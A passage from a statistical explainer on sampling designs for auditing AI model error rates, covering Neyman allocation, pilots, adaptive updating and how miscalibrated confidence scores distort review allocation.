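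The two rules differ slightly for high chances of error. A case with a 30% chance is 6.5 times as likely to be reviewed as one with a 0.5% chance under Neyman's rule, and 7.7 times as likely under YouTube's. YouTube's basic estimator divides by the expected number of videos drawn at each score. The actual number varies, which adds some uncertainty, mostly where violations are common. Liu also describes a version that divides by the actual number, which is the weighted band average from the first section.

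In the running example, with the evenly spread chances from before, very narrow bands would lower the variance by only 7% compared with Neyman allocation over the original four bands. YouTube's basic estimator would lower it by 4%. Both figures assume that the auditor knows the exact chance of error for every case. Fogliato and colleagues left case-level sampling out of their study because it adds very little to Neyman allocation with many strata.

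Case-level rates also depend more on individual scores. In an audit of 1,000 cases, a decision with a predicted error of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 0.08% chance of being reviewed. If reviewers drew it and found it wrong, it would count as about 1,200 wrong decisions and raise the estimated error rate by 1.2 percentage points. An error found in band A under Neyman allocation would raise it by 0.17 points.

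### Active statistical inference

Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in 2024, gives each case its own sampling rate and corrects the estimate for the unequal rates. It tends to select cases whose predictions are uncertain. Fisch and colleagues describe their allocation as a simpler version of the same idea, applied to bands instead of cases. A later variant, robust active inference, first collects a small set of labels to guard against errors in the measure of uncertainty.

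Liu and colleagues tested robust and ordinary active inference on the 19 question-answering systems with 250 labels each. Robust active inference had a lower error than the same procedure with equal sampling rates for 18 systems. A proportional sample from ten bands is a harder comparison because it also uses the scores. Robust active inference beat it for only four systems, and ordinary active inference beat it for seven. The robust version also exceeded its 250-label budget in about 48% of the runs, since it controls only the expected number of labels. Allowing for the extra labels did not change the counts.

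### Case-level rates within strata

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose combining the two approaches to monitor models at Amazon. The auditor divides the cases into strata, allots reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size, and samples at case-level rates within it. They tested the method on six datasets. The table shows each design's efficiency as a multiple of that of a simple random sample, for the settings the paper highlights.

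| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Case-level rates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
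| Digits, smaller set | 3.78% | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Digits, smaller set | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Amazon's own data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Amazon's own data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combined method was usually the best of the three, but many differences were small compared with the uncertainty of the simulations. It beat both others by more than two standard errors only on the breast-cancer data.

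The strata-only column is a poor guide to confidence bands, because most of its strata came from other features, such as the predicted digit or the brightness of an image. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro use proportional allocation because they consider Neyman allocation infeasible without labels. But an auditor who trusts the scores enough to set case-level rates can also use them to estimate the S_h.

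Their method would be a bad choice if the strata were confidence bands. In the running example, again assuming evenly spread chances of error, its variance would be about 50% higher than that of Neyman allocation over the same four bands. Proportional allocation would still put 700 of the 1,000 reviews in band A, and the case-level rates could only move reviews within each band. The method makes more sense for strata such as product lines or model versions, where each stratum contains both high-confidence and low-confidence decisions.

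The large gains on MNIST and on Amazon's own data show how many reviews unequal sampling can save when a model is very accurate and its errors are concentrated. Suppose 5% of the cases have an error rate of 20% and the other 95% have no errors. Neyman allocation would then be about 25 times as efficient as a simple random sample, leaving aside the few reviews needed to check the larger group. If one in 2,000 decisions in the larger group were wrong, it would be only about six times as efficient. The gain therefore depends heavily on the error rate among the most confident decisions, which is the hardest rate for an auditor to estimate.

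## How can the allocation be set before the errors are known?

Neyman's formula requires the standard deviation within each band, which an auditor could calculate exactly only by reviewing every case. The auditor therefore has to predict it from the confidence scores, earlier audits, a pilot, or the current reviews as they come in. With scores or earlier audits, the auditor can fix the number of reviews in every band before the audit starts. With a pilot or continual updating, the errors found early affect how many cases the auditor reviews later, which complicates both the allocation and the estimate.

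### Calculating S_h from the scores

If the scores are calibrated, the auditor can replace p_h with e_h, the average predicted error in band h:

n_h = n × W_h √(e_h(1 − e_h)) / (sum over all bands of W_h √(e_h(1 − e_h)))

This is score-based allocation. It depends only on each band's average predicted error, not on how widely the predictions vary within the band.

In the running example, calibrated scores would give the ideal allocation of 416, 288, 219 and 77 reviews. Much cruder predictions would do almost as well. If the auditor used the midpoint of each band's range of predicted errors, from 0.25% in A to 22.5% in D, the allocation would be 378, 284, 248 and 90 reviews, and the variance would be only 0.9% higher.

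Liu and colleagues extend the formula to outcomes with a middle value, such as a tie between two responses. Suppose reviewers can also mark a decision as half wrong, which counts as 1/2. Then

S_h² = e_h(1 − e_h) − t_h / 4

where t_h is the average predicted chance of a half-wrong decision. The extra term matters because an average of 1/2 can mean that every decision is half wrong, with no variation at all, or that half of them are entirely wrong.

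Score-based allocation needs no extra round of reviews, but it depends on the scores roughly indicating where errors occur. The auditor may have no evidence that they do.

### Using earlier audits

An organisation that audits the same model every quarter can estimate each S_h from past reviews. One audit is often too small for this because it may find no errors in band A. Four audits would contain 1,664 reviews of band A and about eight errors. The estimate of S_A would then typically be off by about 17%, which raises the variance of the next audit by around 1%.

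The auditor can also compare possible allocations by simulating audits on old reviews. Liu and colleagues recommend this and advise using past data that matches the planned audit as closely as possible, including in the scoring model, the review procedure and the number of labels. Old reviews are much less useful when the organisation replaces the model or starts sending it different cases. If the band boundaries have moved, the auditor has to weight the old reviews, because a new band may combine cases that had different chances of selection.

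### Why pilots struggle with rare errors

If there are no useful scores or past audits, the standard advice is to run a pilot. The auditor reviews a few cases from every band, estimates each S_h, and uses Neyman's formula to allocate the remaining reviews.

Suppose the auditor in the running example spends 200 of the 1,000 reviews on a pilot, 50 in each band. The 50 reviews in band A have a 78% chance of finding no errors. If they find none, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns band A no further reviews. With only 50 reviews in band A and the other 950 divided optimally among the other bands, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points, compared with 0.375 for Neyman allocation and 0.495 for a simple random sample.

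Overestimating S_A does much less damage. If the pilot finds one error in band A, the estimated standard deviation is 0.14, twice the true value. Band A would get about 586 reviews instead of 416, but the variance would be only 12% above the minimum.

A larger pilot doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor would need 598 reviews in band A to have a 95% chance of finding even one error there. That is more than Neyman allocation assigns to the band in the whole audit.

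Kumar and Raj tried pilots of 5, 10 and 20 reviews per band and saw no way to know the best size in advance. In large audits, the biggest pilot worked best. In small audits, going from 5 to 10 reviews helped, but going to 20 made the estimate much less precise because too few reviews remained to allocate.

### Adding half an error

Choi and colleagues avoid estimates of zero with a small adjustment. They reviewed ten answers per band in the pilot and estimated each band's error rate as

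(errors + 1/2) / (reviews + 1)

Ten reviews without an error then imply an error rate of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 0.21. The true standard deviation in band A is 0.07, so the adjustment overstates it threefold. Overstating it is safer than understating it, because a large band then gets extra reviews instead of no further ones.

The adjusted pilot still gives little information about the most confident bands. With ten reviews each in A and B, the auditor would find no errors in either band about 70% of the time, and would then treat the two as equally variable. If the auditor also found one error in C and three in D, the final allocation would be 635, 188, 127 and 50 reviews. As a fixed design, this has 21% more variance than the minimum, compared with 56% more for proportional allocation and 24% more for equal allocation, which needs no pilot.

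When a pilot finds no errors, the adjusted estimate depends only on the number of reviews. A hundred clean reviews would give a standard deviation of 0.070, which is almost exactly right for band A, but they would give the same estimate for a band with one error in a million cases.

### When an equal split is better

Sukhatme studied small pilots by simulation in 1935, soon after Neyman introduced his rule, and concluded that the rule still worked well. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, are more pessimistic. They consider experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. Neyman's rule assigns more people to the group whose outcomes vary more, and the alternative is to split people equally.

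If the two groups have similar standard deviations, an equal split is close to the best one, and an allocation based on a noisy pilot is likely to be worse. Each range in the table gives the ratios of the two standard deviations for which the pilot-based allocation does worse than an equal split.

| Distribution of outcomes | Pilot of 20 people | Pilot of 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 to 1.43 | 0.81 to 1.23 |
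| Skewed (chi-squared) | 0.49 to 2.22 | 0.64 to 1.61 |

The ranges widen when outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Cai and Rafi measure this by kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. For right-or-wrong outcomes it is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which gives 1.8 in band D and an extreme 198 in band A.

For bands of unequal size, the products W_h S_h replace the standard deviations. In the running example, the products for A, B and C differ by at most a factor of 1.9, so an allocation based on a small pilot is unlikely to beat equal allocation among these three.

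Cai and Rafi also show that, with two groups, Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance of an equal split, but can increase it without limit, because a pilot can make a highly variable group look almost constant. Blackwell and colleagues had argued that the rule performs well even after small pilots, but their simulations used only normally distributed outcomes, as Cai and Rafi point out. An auditor of rare errors has more reason to side with Cai and Rafi, whose simulations support moving the estimated allocation part of the way towards an equal split.

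### How reusing the pilot biases the estimate

Averaging all the reviews in each band after the second round can make the estimate too low, even though the auditor selected every case at random.

This example uses the same pilot of 50 reviews per band, but without the half-count adjustment. If the pilot finds no errors in band A, which happens 78% of the time, the band gets no more reviews and its estimated error rate stays at zero. If the pilot finds one error, the band gets about 536 more reviews. Their error rate is 0.5% on average, the true rate, so they lower the estimate from the pilot's 2% to about 0.63%. Averaged over all possible pilots, the estimate for band A is 0.14% instead of 0.5%. This alone lowers the expected estimate of the overall error rate from 2.51% to 2.26%, assuming that the auditor knows S_h in the other bands.

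The bias arises because the pilot's result affects how much weight the pilot gets in the average. A pilot that finds too few errors leads to few further reviews and so keeps a large weight, while later reviews outweigh a pilot that finds too many. In this example a larger budget would not remove the bias, because band A would get none of the extra reviews if its pilot found no errors.

Bias matters much less when every band gets many later reviews. With ten pilot reviews per band and the half-count adjustment, the bias in the running example would be about 0.03 percentage points, compared with a standard error of about 0.4.

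### Counting the pilot exactly

Choi and colleagues remove the bias by treating the pilot cases as a known part of the band. If the pilot covers m_h cases, then

estimated errors in band h = errors found in the pilot + (N_h − m_h) × error rate in the later sample

The auditor adds up these totals and divides by the number of cases. Once the pilot is complete, the size of the later sample is fixed, and the auditor draws it at random from the cases outside the pilot. The later sample's error rate is therefore correct on average for those cases, whatever the pilot found. The errors in the pilot are already known, so the total is unbiased too.

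Suppose the pilot finds one error among 50 cases in band A, and a later sample of 400 finds two. Applying the later error rate of 0.5% to the 69,950 cases outside the pilot gives about 350 errors, and adding the pilot error makes about 351. Pooling all 450 reviews would instead give about 467, because the pilot error would count as 156 errors rather than one.

The drawback is that the pilot now contributes almost nothing to precision. Liu and colleagues call this method Completion, and show that under proportional allocation it multiplies the variance by

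(1 − P/N) / (1 − P/n)

where P is the total number of pilot reviews. In their experiments, where the pilot used a fifth of the labels and the labels covered a quarter of the cases, this comes to an increase of 19%. In the running example, it would be 25% for a pilot of 200 reviews and 4% for a pilot of 40. So a pilot large enough to be informative is also expensive to set aside.

An unbiased formula does not fix a bad allocation either. The formula requires at least one later review in every band. If band A got only one and the reviewed decision turned out to be wrong, the formula would project that error onto all 69,950 remaining cases.

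Liu and colleagues also tested a compromise called Composite, a weighted average of the pilot's error rate and the Completion estimate. It stays unbiased because the auditor chooses the weights before the pilot. If the final numbers of reviews match the plan, Composite is exactly as precise as a single-stage audit. The weights become less suitable as the numbers depart further from the plan.

### Updating after every review

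The auditor can recalculate the allocation as results arrive instead of relying on one pilot. Kumar and Raj found that repeated updating lowered the variance by 5% to 18% compared with a single recalculation. It also made the size of the first round matter less, and five reviews per band worked as well as ten. However, they used the variance estimated from each sample, which leaves out any bias and is too low when a band's first few reviews reveal no errors and it therefore gets few more.

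In their chart reviews, Hahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation, which is volatile in early batches, with the more robust median absolute deviation. This measure is a poor choice for right-or-wrong outcomes because it equals zero whenever fewer than half the decisions are wrong. That may help explain why they found that a simple random sample often did about as well as Neyman's rule.

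*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) deals with the volatility by adding randomness. Its method starts from Wright's step-by-step allocation, in which the next review goes to the band where it lowers the variance most. An auditor who used the estimated S_h in this rule would never return to a band with an estimate of zero. TS-Neyman instead draws a plausible value of S_h² for each band, from a range that is wide when the band has had few reviews. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for making repeated choices under uncertainty.

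After at least two initial reviews per band, each step works as follows:

1. For every band, draw a random value of S_h² equal to (ν₀s₀² + (n_h − 1)s_h²) / X. Here s_h² is the variance of the band's reviews so far, and s₀² is a starting guess that counts as much as ν₀ reviews. X is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n_h − 1 degrees of freedom, which is also its average value.
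2. Calculate W_h² S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)), the reduction in variance from one more review if that draw were correct.
3. Review one case from the band with the largest reduction, update its variance, and repeat.

If reviews take different amounts of time, the auditor divides the reduction by c_h. Morikawa and colleagues prove that, as the number of reviews grows, the shares converge to the Neyman allocation and the estimate becomes as precise as if the auditor had known every S_h from the start.

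They tested the method on simulated model errors in five bands, with error rates from 2% to 35%. They also tested it on a classifier of online comments, splitting the comments by the classifier's confidence into five equal bands with error rates from 2.1% to 31.2%. The table shows the mean squared error divided by that of Neyman allocation with known S_h, for budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels.

| Method | Simulated errors | Online comments |
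|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| One pilot, then Neyman's formula | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Step-by-step updating without random draws | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |

Values below 1 are probably simulation noise. On the comments, the last two methods fell further behind as the budget grew, because they gave some bands too few labels early on and never corrected this. With 2,000 labels, updating without random draws assigned 1,506 to the least confident band, where the ideal number was 703. TS-Neyman assigned 695.

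The comparison somewhat favors TS-Neyman. The worst-performing alternatives treat an estimated variance of zero as the true variance, which a half-count adjustment would prevent, and the tests do not include score-based allocation. Rare errors are also the main cause of the alternatives' poor results. On normally distributed data, updating without random draws matched the ideal allocation with five initial reviews per band.

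Band A would be harder than either test because its error rate is a quarter of the lowest rate in those tests. As long as the auditor finds no errors there, the draws depend entirely on the starting guess. Suppose this guess is 0.0245, the variance over all cases, and carries the weight of two reviews. By a rough calculation, an auditor who kept finding no errors in band A would end up doing about 150 reviews there instead of 416, and there is a 47% chance of finding no errors in 150 reviews. It would be sensible to use a separate starting guess for each band, based on its scores.

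TS-Neyman also assumes that each result arrives before the auditor selects the next case. Reviewers working in parallel would have to update in batches, which Morikawa and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis.

### Learned and score-based allocations compared

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a pilot improves on the scores. For each of their 19 question-answering systems, they used 50 of 250 labels for a proportional pilot, about five per band. They divided the other 200 by the scores or by a learned rule based on the pilot. The learned rule used the square root of the standard deviation of the difference between outcome and score, with the square root moderating differences between bands. If the estimate for any band was zero, the rule reverted to proportional allocation.

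The result depended heavily on how they combined the labels. The learned allocation had a lower mean squared error than a single-stage proportional sample for 14 of the 19 systems when they averaged all the labels in each band, which they call Pooling, but for only one system with Composite and none with Completion. Pooling did best despite a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points.

Even with Pooling, the learned allocation never beat the score-based one. The table compares score-based allocation with the learned allocation and two mixtures. All use Pooling and the same pilots and budget. Coverage is the share of simulated audits in which a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

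| Division of the remaining labels | Systems with lower error than score-based | Median error relative to score-based | Coverage across systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | – | 1.000 | 93.75% to 95.08% |
| Learned | 0 of 19 | 1.096 | 75.24% to 91.22% |
| Average of learned and proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.016 | 92.17% to 94.02% |
| Average of learned and score-based | 17 of 19 | 0.926 | 88.09% to 93.54% |

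The pilot therefore contained useful information, but five labels per band were too few to rely on alone. Averaging the learned and score-based numbers lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of about 7% across all 19. It also picked the best system in 99.40% of simulations, compared with 99.07% for a single-stage proportional sample.

The gain did not appear in the human preference data, where the same average beat score-based allocation in only one of eight comparisons. In one of the eight, at least one band had an estimated standard deviation of zero in every simulation, so the learned rule always defaulted to proportional allocation.

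### Why the intervals are too narrow

Averaging the learned and score-based allocations gives better estimates but less reliable intervals. Liu and colleagues traced this problem by studying the purely learned allocation, where the intervals are even less reliable.

They began with Composite, which is unbiased and whose estimated variance is right on average, but its 95% intervals covered the truth only 84.97% to 92.99% of the time. The estimated variance was usually too small, with a median of 55% to 75% of the true variance, and occasional very large values raised the average. When they used the true variance instead, coverage rose to between 93.97% and 95.20%.

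With Pooling, using the true variance raised coverage only to between 86.76% and 95.06%. Also subtracting the bias brought coverage to the intended level, but an auditor could not do that without knowing the answer.

An auditor who has to report an interval has good reason to fix the allocation in advance, using the confidence scores or earlier audits, because setting it from pilot results in the same audit can introduce bias. Pilot results can still improve the next audit, where they count as past data and don't cause this bias.

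## What goes wrong when the confidence scores are miscalibrated?

Score-based allocation assumes that the model's confidence scores are accurate. Suppose the model in the running example is overconfident, and its average scores in the four bands imply error rates of 0.02%, 1%, 8% and 22%, while the true rates are still 0.5%, 3%, 12% and 30%. The audit's estimate would still be right on average, and the bands could still be well chosen, but the allocation would lose most of its advantage.

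### The estimate stays unbiased

If the organisation skipped the reviews and estimated the overall error rate from these scores, it would get 1.29%, about half the true 2.51%. The weighted estimate avoids this mistake because it uses the scores only to sort the cases. Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for StratPPI, whose confidence intervals keep their nominal coverage in large samples whether or not the scores used for the allocation are calibrated.

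The large-sample condition matters when errors are rare. The overconfident scores would give band A 166 reviews instead of 416, which raises the chance of finding no errors there from 12% to 44%. In those audits, the usual formula would give a variance estimate of zero for band A, which contributes 71% of the true variance. Liu and colleagues saw intervals fail in this way when they audited one question-answering system with 100 labels, score-based allocation and no pilot. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85.53% of the time.

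Overconfident scores also lead an auditor to plan too few reviews. An auditor who used them in the minimum-variance formula would expect a standard error of 0.19 percentage points from 1,000 reviews, but would get 0.45. To reach a target of 0.25 points, the auditor would plan 572 reviews and get a standard error of 0.60.

### Which bands keep their members

If miscalibration changes the scores but not their order, bands with equal numbers of cases keep the same members. Boundaries chosen by k-means could move, because k-means uses the distances between scores. Fogliato and colleagues found that recalibrating the predictions did not appear to affect their bands or the precision of proportional allocation.

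Fixed cut-offs offer no such protection. Suppose a model's scores imply only half the true chance of error. A decision with a 20% chance of being wrong then gets a score of 0.90 instead of 0.80 and lands in band C instead of band D, as does every other case that calibrated scores would put in D. Band D then consists entirely of cases that calibrated scores would have sent to human review, because the organisation's threshold of 0.70 now accepts decisions with up to a 60% chance of being wrong.

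*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) shows that the same confidence cut-off can correspond to very different error rates for a single model. Of the answers with confidence of at least 0.9, 3.9% were wrong on biosecurity questions, 7.5% on cybersecurity questions, and 38.1% on questions about scientific papers, though only 21 answers in the last group passed the cut-off. The scores were more reliable for ranking answers than for estimating error rates. Removing the least confident 40% of answers raised accuracy from 85.2% to 97.1% for biosecurity and from 63.4% to 78.9% for cybersecurity.

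Scores in the wrong order do more lasting harm, because they mix good and bad decisions in the same band. Suppose the scores of a random half of the cases in the running example were shuffled among those cases. The band shares would stay the same, but the error rates would move halfway towards the overall average, to 1.5%, 2.8%, 7.3% and 16.3%. Even an auditor who knew these rates could reduce the variance by only 13% compared with a simple random sample, instead of 42%. Recalibration can't recover the difference, because it changes the numbers attached to the scores without moving the shuffled cases back to their original bands.

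In the extreme case, confidence scores are unrelated to error rates. *SenseAI* (2026), a dataset of 1,439 judgments about financial news, reports that people corrected judgments with 70% confidence about as often as those with 60%. Its counts for the confidence bands add up to 1,454, not 1,439, so the figures should be treated with some caution.

### What a wrong allocation costs

When the auditor uses the scores to compute S_h, their size matters as well as their order. The cost of a mistake follows from the sum of squares in Neyman's own proof, which gives the amount by which an allocation's variance exceeds the minimum. Let T be the sum of the W_h S_h and n*_h the best number of reviews for band h, so that W_h S_h = n*_h × T / n. Substituting this turns the excess into T² / n² times the sum of (n_h − n*_h)² / n_h. The minimum variance is T² / n, and dividing by it gives the loss formula:

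relative excess variance = (1/n) × sum over bands of (n_h − n*_h)² / n_h

Each band's contribution to the variance of the estimate has the number of reviews the auditor actually does there in its denominator, so taking 100 reviews away from a band raises the variance more than adding 100 would lower it.

It also helps to express the loss in terms of the errors in S_h. Suppose the auditor uses k_h times the true standard deviation in band h, and let a_h = n*_h / n be the band's ideal share of the reviews. The band then gets n × a_h k_h / (sum of a_h k_h) reviews, and the loss formula becomes

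variance / minimum variance = (sum of a_h k_h) × (sum of a_h / k_h)

If every k_h is the same, the factors cancel and the allocation is still optimal, because it depends only on the ratios between the standard deviations. For example, scores that implied a quarter of the true error rate in every band would put the overall rate at 0.63% instead of 2.51%. But they would roughly halve every S_h, since S_h is roughly the square root of the error rate when that rate is small. The allocation would be 406, 283, 224 and 87 reviews, with a variance only 0.1% above the minimum.

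If the auditor gets only one band wrong, the loss is

a(1 − a) × (k − 1)² / k

Setting S_h in band A to half or twice its true value raises the variance of the estimate by 12%. Setting it to a fifth of its true value raises the variance by 78%. The same fivefold error in band D raises it by 23%, because the optimal allocation gives D only 8% of the reviews.

According to this formula, understating S_h by some factor causes the same loss as overstating it by that factor, but large understatements are much easier to make. A right-or-wrong outcome cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, which is about seven times the true value in band A, so the loss from overstating S_A is at most 127%. But as the scores in band A approach 1, the implied standard deviation approaches zero, and the loss from understating S_A grows without bound unless the auditor sets a minimum number of reviews.

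### The running example with overconfident scores

The next table applies the loss formula to the overconfident scores. The last column gives each band's term in the sum, which the formula then divides by 1,000.

| Band | Implied error rate | True error rate | Implied S_h as a share of the true S_h | Reviews | Best number | (n_h − n*_h)² / n_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 0.5% | 20% | 166 | 416 | 377 |
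| B | 1% | 3% | 58% | 333 | 288 | 6 |
| C | 8% | 12% | 83% | 363 | 219 | 57 |
| D | 22% | 30% | 90% | 138 | 77 | 27 |
| All | 1.29% | 2.51% | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 467 |

The variance is 47% above the minimum, and band A accounts for four fifths of the excess. The scores in band A are off by less than half a percentage point, the smallest absolute error of any band, but they understate the error rate by a factor of 25 and therefore the standard deviation, S_h, by a factor of five. In band D, an error of eight percentage points barely changes S_h.

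Overconfident scores raise the standard error under Neyman allocation from 0.375 to 0.454 percentage points. Proportional allocation gives 0.469, so the auditor loses five sixths of the reduction in variance that Neyman allocation offers over it. Equal allocation would have been better, at 0.418.

The result is much worse if band A also has more errors than expected. The next table gives the standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 reviews when band A's true error rate is 0.5% and when it is 2%. The scores, and therefore the score-based allocation, are the same in both columns.

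| Design | Band A at 0.5% | Band A at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation with known S_h | 0.375 | 0.529 |
| Equal allocation | 0.418 | 0.679 |
| Score-based allocation, overconfident scores | 0.454 | 0.799 |
| Proportional allocation | 0.469 | 0.567 |
| Simple random sample | 0.495 | 0.586 |

At 2%, the score-based audit has almost twice the variance of proportional allocation. Its 1,000 reviews are as precise as a simple random sample of 538 cases. Proportional allocation is the safest of the practical designs here because it gives band A 700 reviews regardless of the scores.

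### How overconfident are current models?

Recent measurements suggest that models often overstate their confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, usually above 90. In that range, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. An auditor who trusted the OpenAI model's scores would understate the standard deviation among its most confident answers by a factor of about 2.7.

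Even the best-calibrated model may be overconfident. Of the eight models Choi and colleagues tested on exam questions with images, Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, but its average confidence was still 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy. An organisation also cannot rely on accuracy to identify a well-calibrated model. In *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated.

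Miscalibration also depends on which confidence measure is used. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared two measures on the same answers from five models. The confidence the models stated in words averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probability they assigned to their own output. One model, Gemma-3-4B, got only 15.7% of the answers right, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about stronger models. But an auditor who can choose between the two measures has reason to check both against past reviews first.

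Overconfident scores can still be in roughly the right order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model greatly overestimated its chances, but more often than not it had given higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve than to those it didn't. Scores like these are good enough for sorting cases into bands, but too distorted for calculating S_h.

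All these tests used difficult questions, and a model that handles routine cases will have smaller gaps. The average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the error rate, so it is at most 2.51 points in the running example. But a small gap can still distort the allocation, which depends on the factor by which the scores understate the errors. In band A, confidence is 99.98% and accuracy is 99.5%, a gap of only about half a point, yet the actual error rate is 25 times what the scores imply.

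### When the most confident band gets too few reviews

The clearest real example comes from the simulations by Liu and colleagues, in which one question-answering system's top band got five labels instead of 25. The scores in that band were almost exactly 1, but human judges failed 23% of its 100 answers, and the standard deviation of their judgments was 0.423. With five labels, the band contributed more than six times as much variance as it would have with 25. The system's mean squared error rose by 71.7%, the largest increase among the 19 systems. The second largest was 51.3%.

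Fogliato and colleagues found the same problem on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. Neyman allocation gave too few labels to images with predictions close to 1, although the model's results on them varied considerably. Fisch and colleagues report a milder case in an appendix. They estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using the average of ten verdicts from a language model as the confidence score. The scores were poorly calibrated, and score-based allocation became "overly aggressive" in larger samples, though it still worked well in small ones. An average of ten verdicts is also coarse, and whenever all ten agree, it implies that the human verdict is certain.

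### Sharpening and softening the scores

These cases suggest that overconfidence causes the damage, but the systems also differ in many other ways. Liu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing the confidence of the scores and keeping the bands, the number of labels and the estimator the same. They replaced each probability p by

p^(1/T) / (sum of the same expression over all possible outcomes)

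where T is called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the probabilities, turning 0.8 into about 0.94, and a temperature of 2 softens them, turning 0.8 into about 0.67.

Sharpening the confidence scores raised the mean squared error in 26 of 27 configurations, and softening them lowered it in 20. The configurations were the 19 question-answering systems and eight comparisons on human preference data. Some of them share data, so they are not 27 independent tests.

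Softening the confidence scores can help by correcting overconfidence and by making the implied standard deviations more alike, which moves the allocation towards the proportional one. In this experiment, softening made the standard deviations more alike in 25 of the 27 configurations, but Liu and colleagues could not separate this effect from the correction of overconfidence.

In the running example, sharpening does more harm than softening even if the original scores are perfectly calibrated. Sharpening each band's average with a temperature of 0.5 leaves band A only 127 reviews, which raises the variance by 88%. Softening with a temperature of 2 gives band A 599 reviews and raises the variance by 20%. An auditor who doesn't know whether the scores are too confident or too cautious therefore risks less by softening them.

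### Why better average calibration need not help

A common measure of miscalibration averages the gap between the implied and true error rates in each band, weighted by the number of cases. It is a poor guide to the quality of an allocation. The next table shows four sets of scores for the running example.

| Scores | Implied error rates in A, B, C, D | Average gap (percentage points) | Reviews in A, B, C, D | Variance above the minimum |
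|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.02%, 1%, 8%, 22% | 1.2 | 166, 333, 363, 138 | 47% |
| Overconfident, then corrected in B, C and D | 0.02%, 3%, 12%, 30% | 0.3 | 125, 431, 328, 116 | 77% |
| A quarter of the true rate in every band | 0.125%, 0.75%, 3%, 7.5% | 1.9 | 406, 283, 224, 87 | 0.1% |
| Overconfident, then softened with T = 2 | 1.4%, 9.1%, 22.8%, 34.7% | 2.8 | 449, 315, 184, 52 | 2% |

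The scores with the smallest average gap produce the worst allocation. Correcting B, C and D removes almost three quarters of the miscalibration, but it makes band A look even less variable compared with the others, so A loses another 41 reviews. The standard error rises to 0.500 percentage points, slightly above that of a simple random sample. This could easily happen in practice, because past reviews of B, C and D find plenty of errors to use in correcting the scores, whereas 400 reviews of band A find about two.

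Softening, by contrast, makes the scores far too pessimistic in every band and more than doubles the average gap, but it brings the ratios between the standard deviations close to the true ratios.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues had a similar result. Softening reduced the average gap in 20 of the 27 configurations and the mean squared error in 20, but not in the same 20. In one of the preference comparisons, the error fell although calibration got worse, so calibration must have improved in some other configuration without the error falling.

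Recalibration helps when it corrects the scores in the confident bands. Fogliato and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with observed rates of correct decisions while keeping their order. Neyman allocation gave more precise estimates with the recalibrated scores. But they fitted the correction on a fully labeled random half of each dataset. An auditor with a few hundred past reviews has far fewer labels to fit it on, especially in the band that matters most.

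When the data differ from the model's training data, the predictions may be a poor guide to where the model is wrong. Proportional allocation would then improve less on a simple random sample, but Neyman allocation could have a much higher variance than proportional allocation.

### What a model update does to fixed bands

Scores can also lose their meaning when the organisation updates the model. Suppose an update leaves every decision in the running example unchanged but raises the scores of 10,000 cases from band B above 0.995. Band A now has 80,000 cases with an error rate of 0.8%, and band B has 10,000 with the same 3%. The estimate is still right on average if the auditor recounts the cases in each band, but if the auditor keeps the old shares of 70% and 20%, the expected estimate is 2.73% instead of 2.51%, and extra reviews will not correct the bias. Keeping the old number of reviews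 in each band is less of a problem, though it makes the variance 14% higher than the minimum for the new bands.

Evidence on how updates change scores comes mostly from models that grade other people's work, which is a different task from rating their own decisions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how strictly successive versions scored essays. Strictness changed in all five updates, and the direction varied even within one family of models. Agreement with human graders improved between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by more between 4.5 and 4.6. An auditor therefore cannot reuse the correction for one update on the next. The study accessed the models through a hosting service where the version behind a name can change, so an organisation using such a service may not notice an update.

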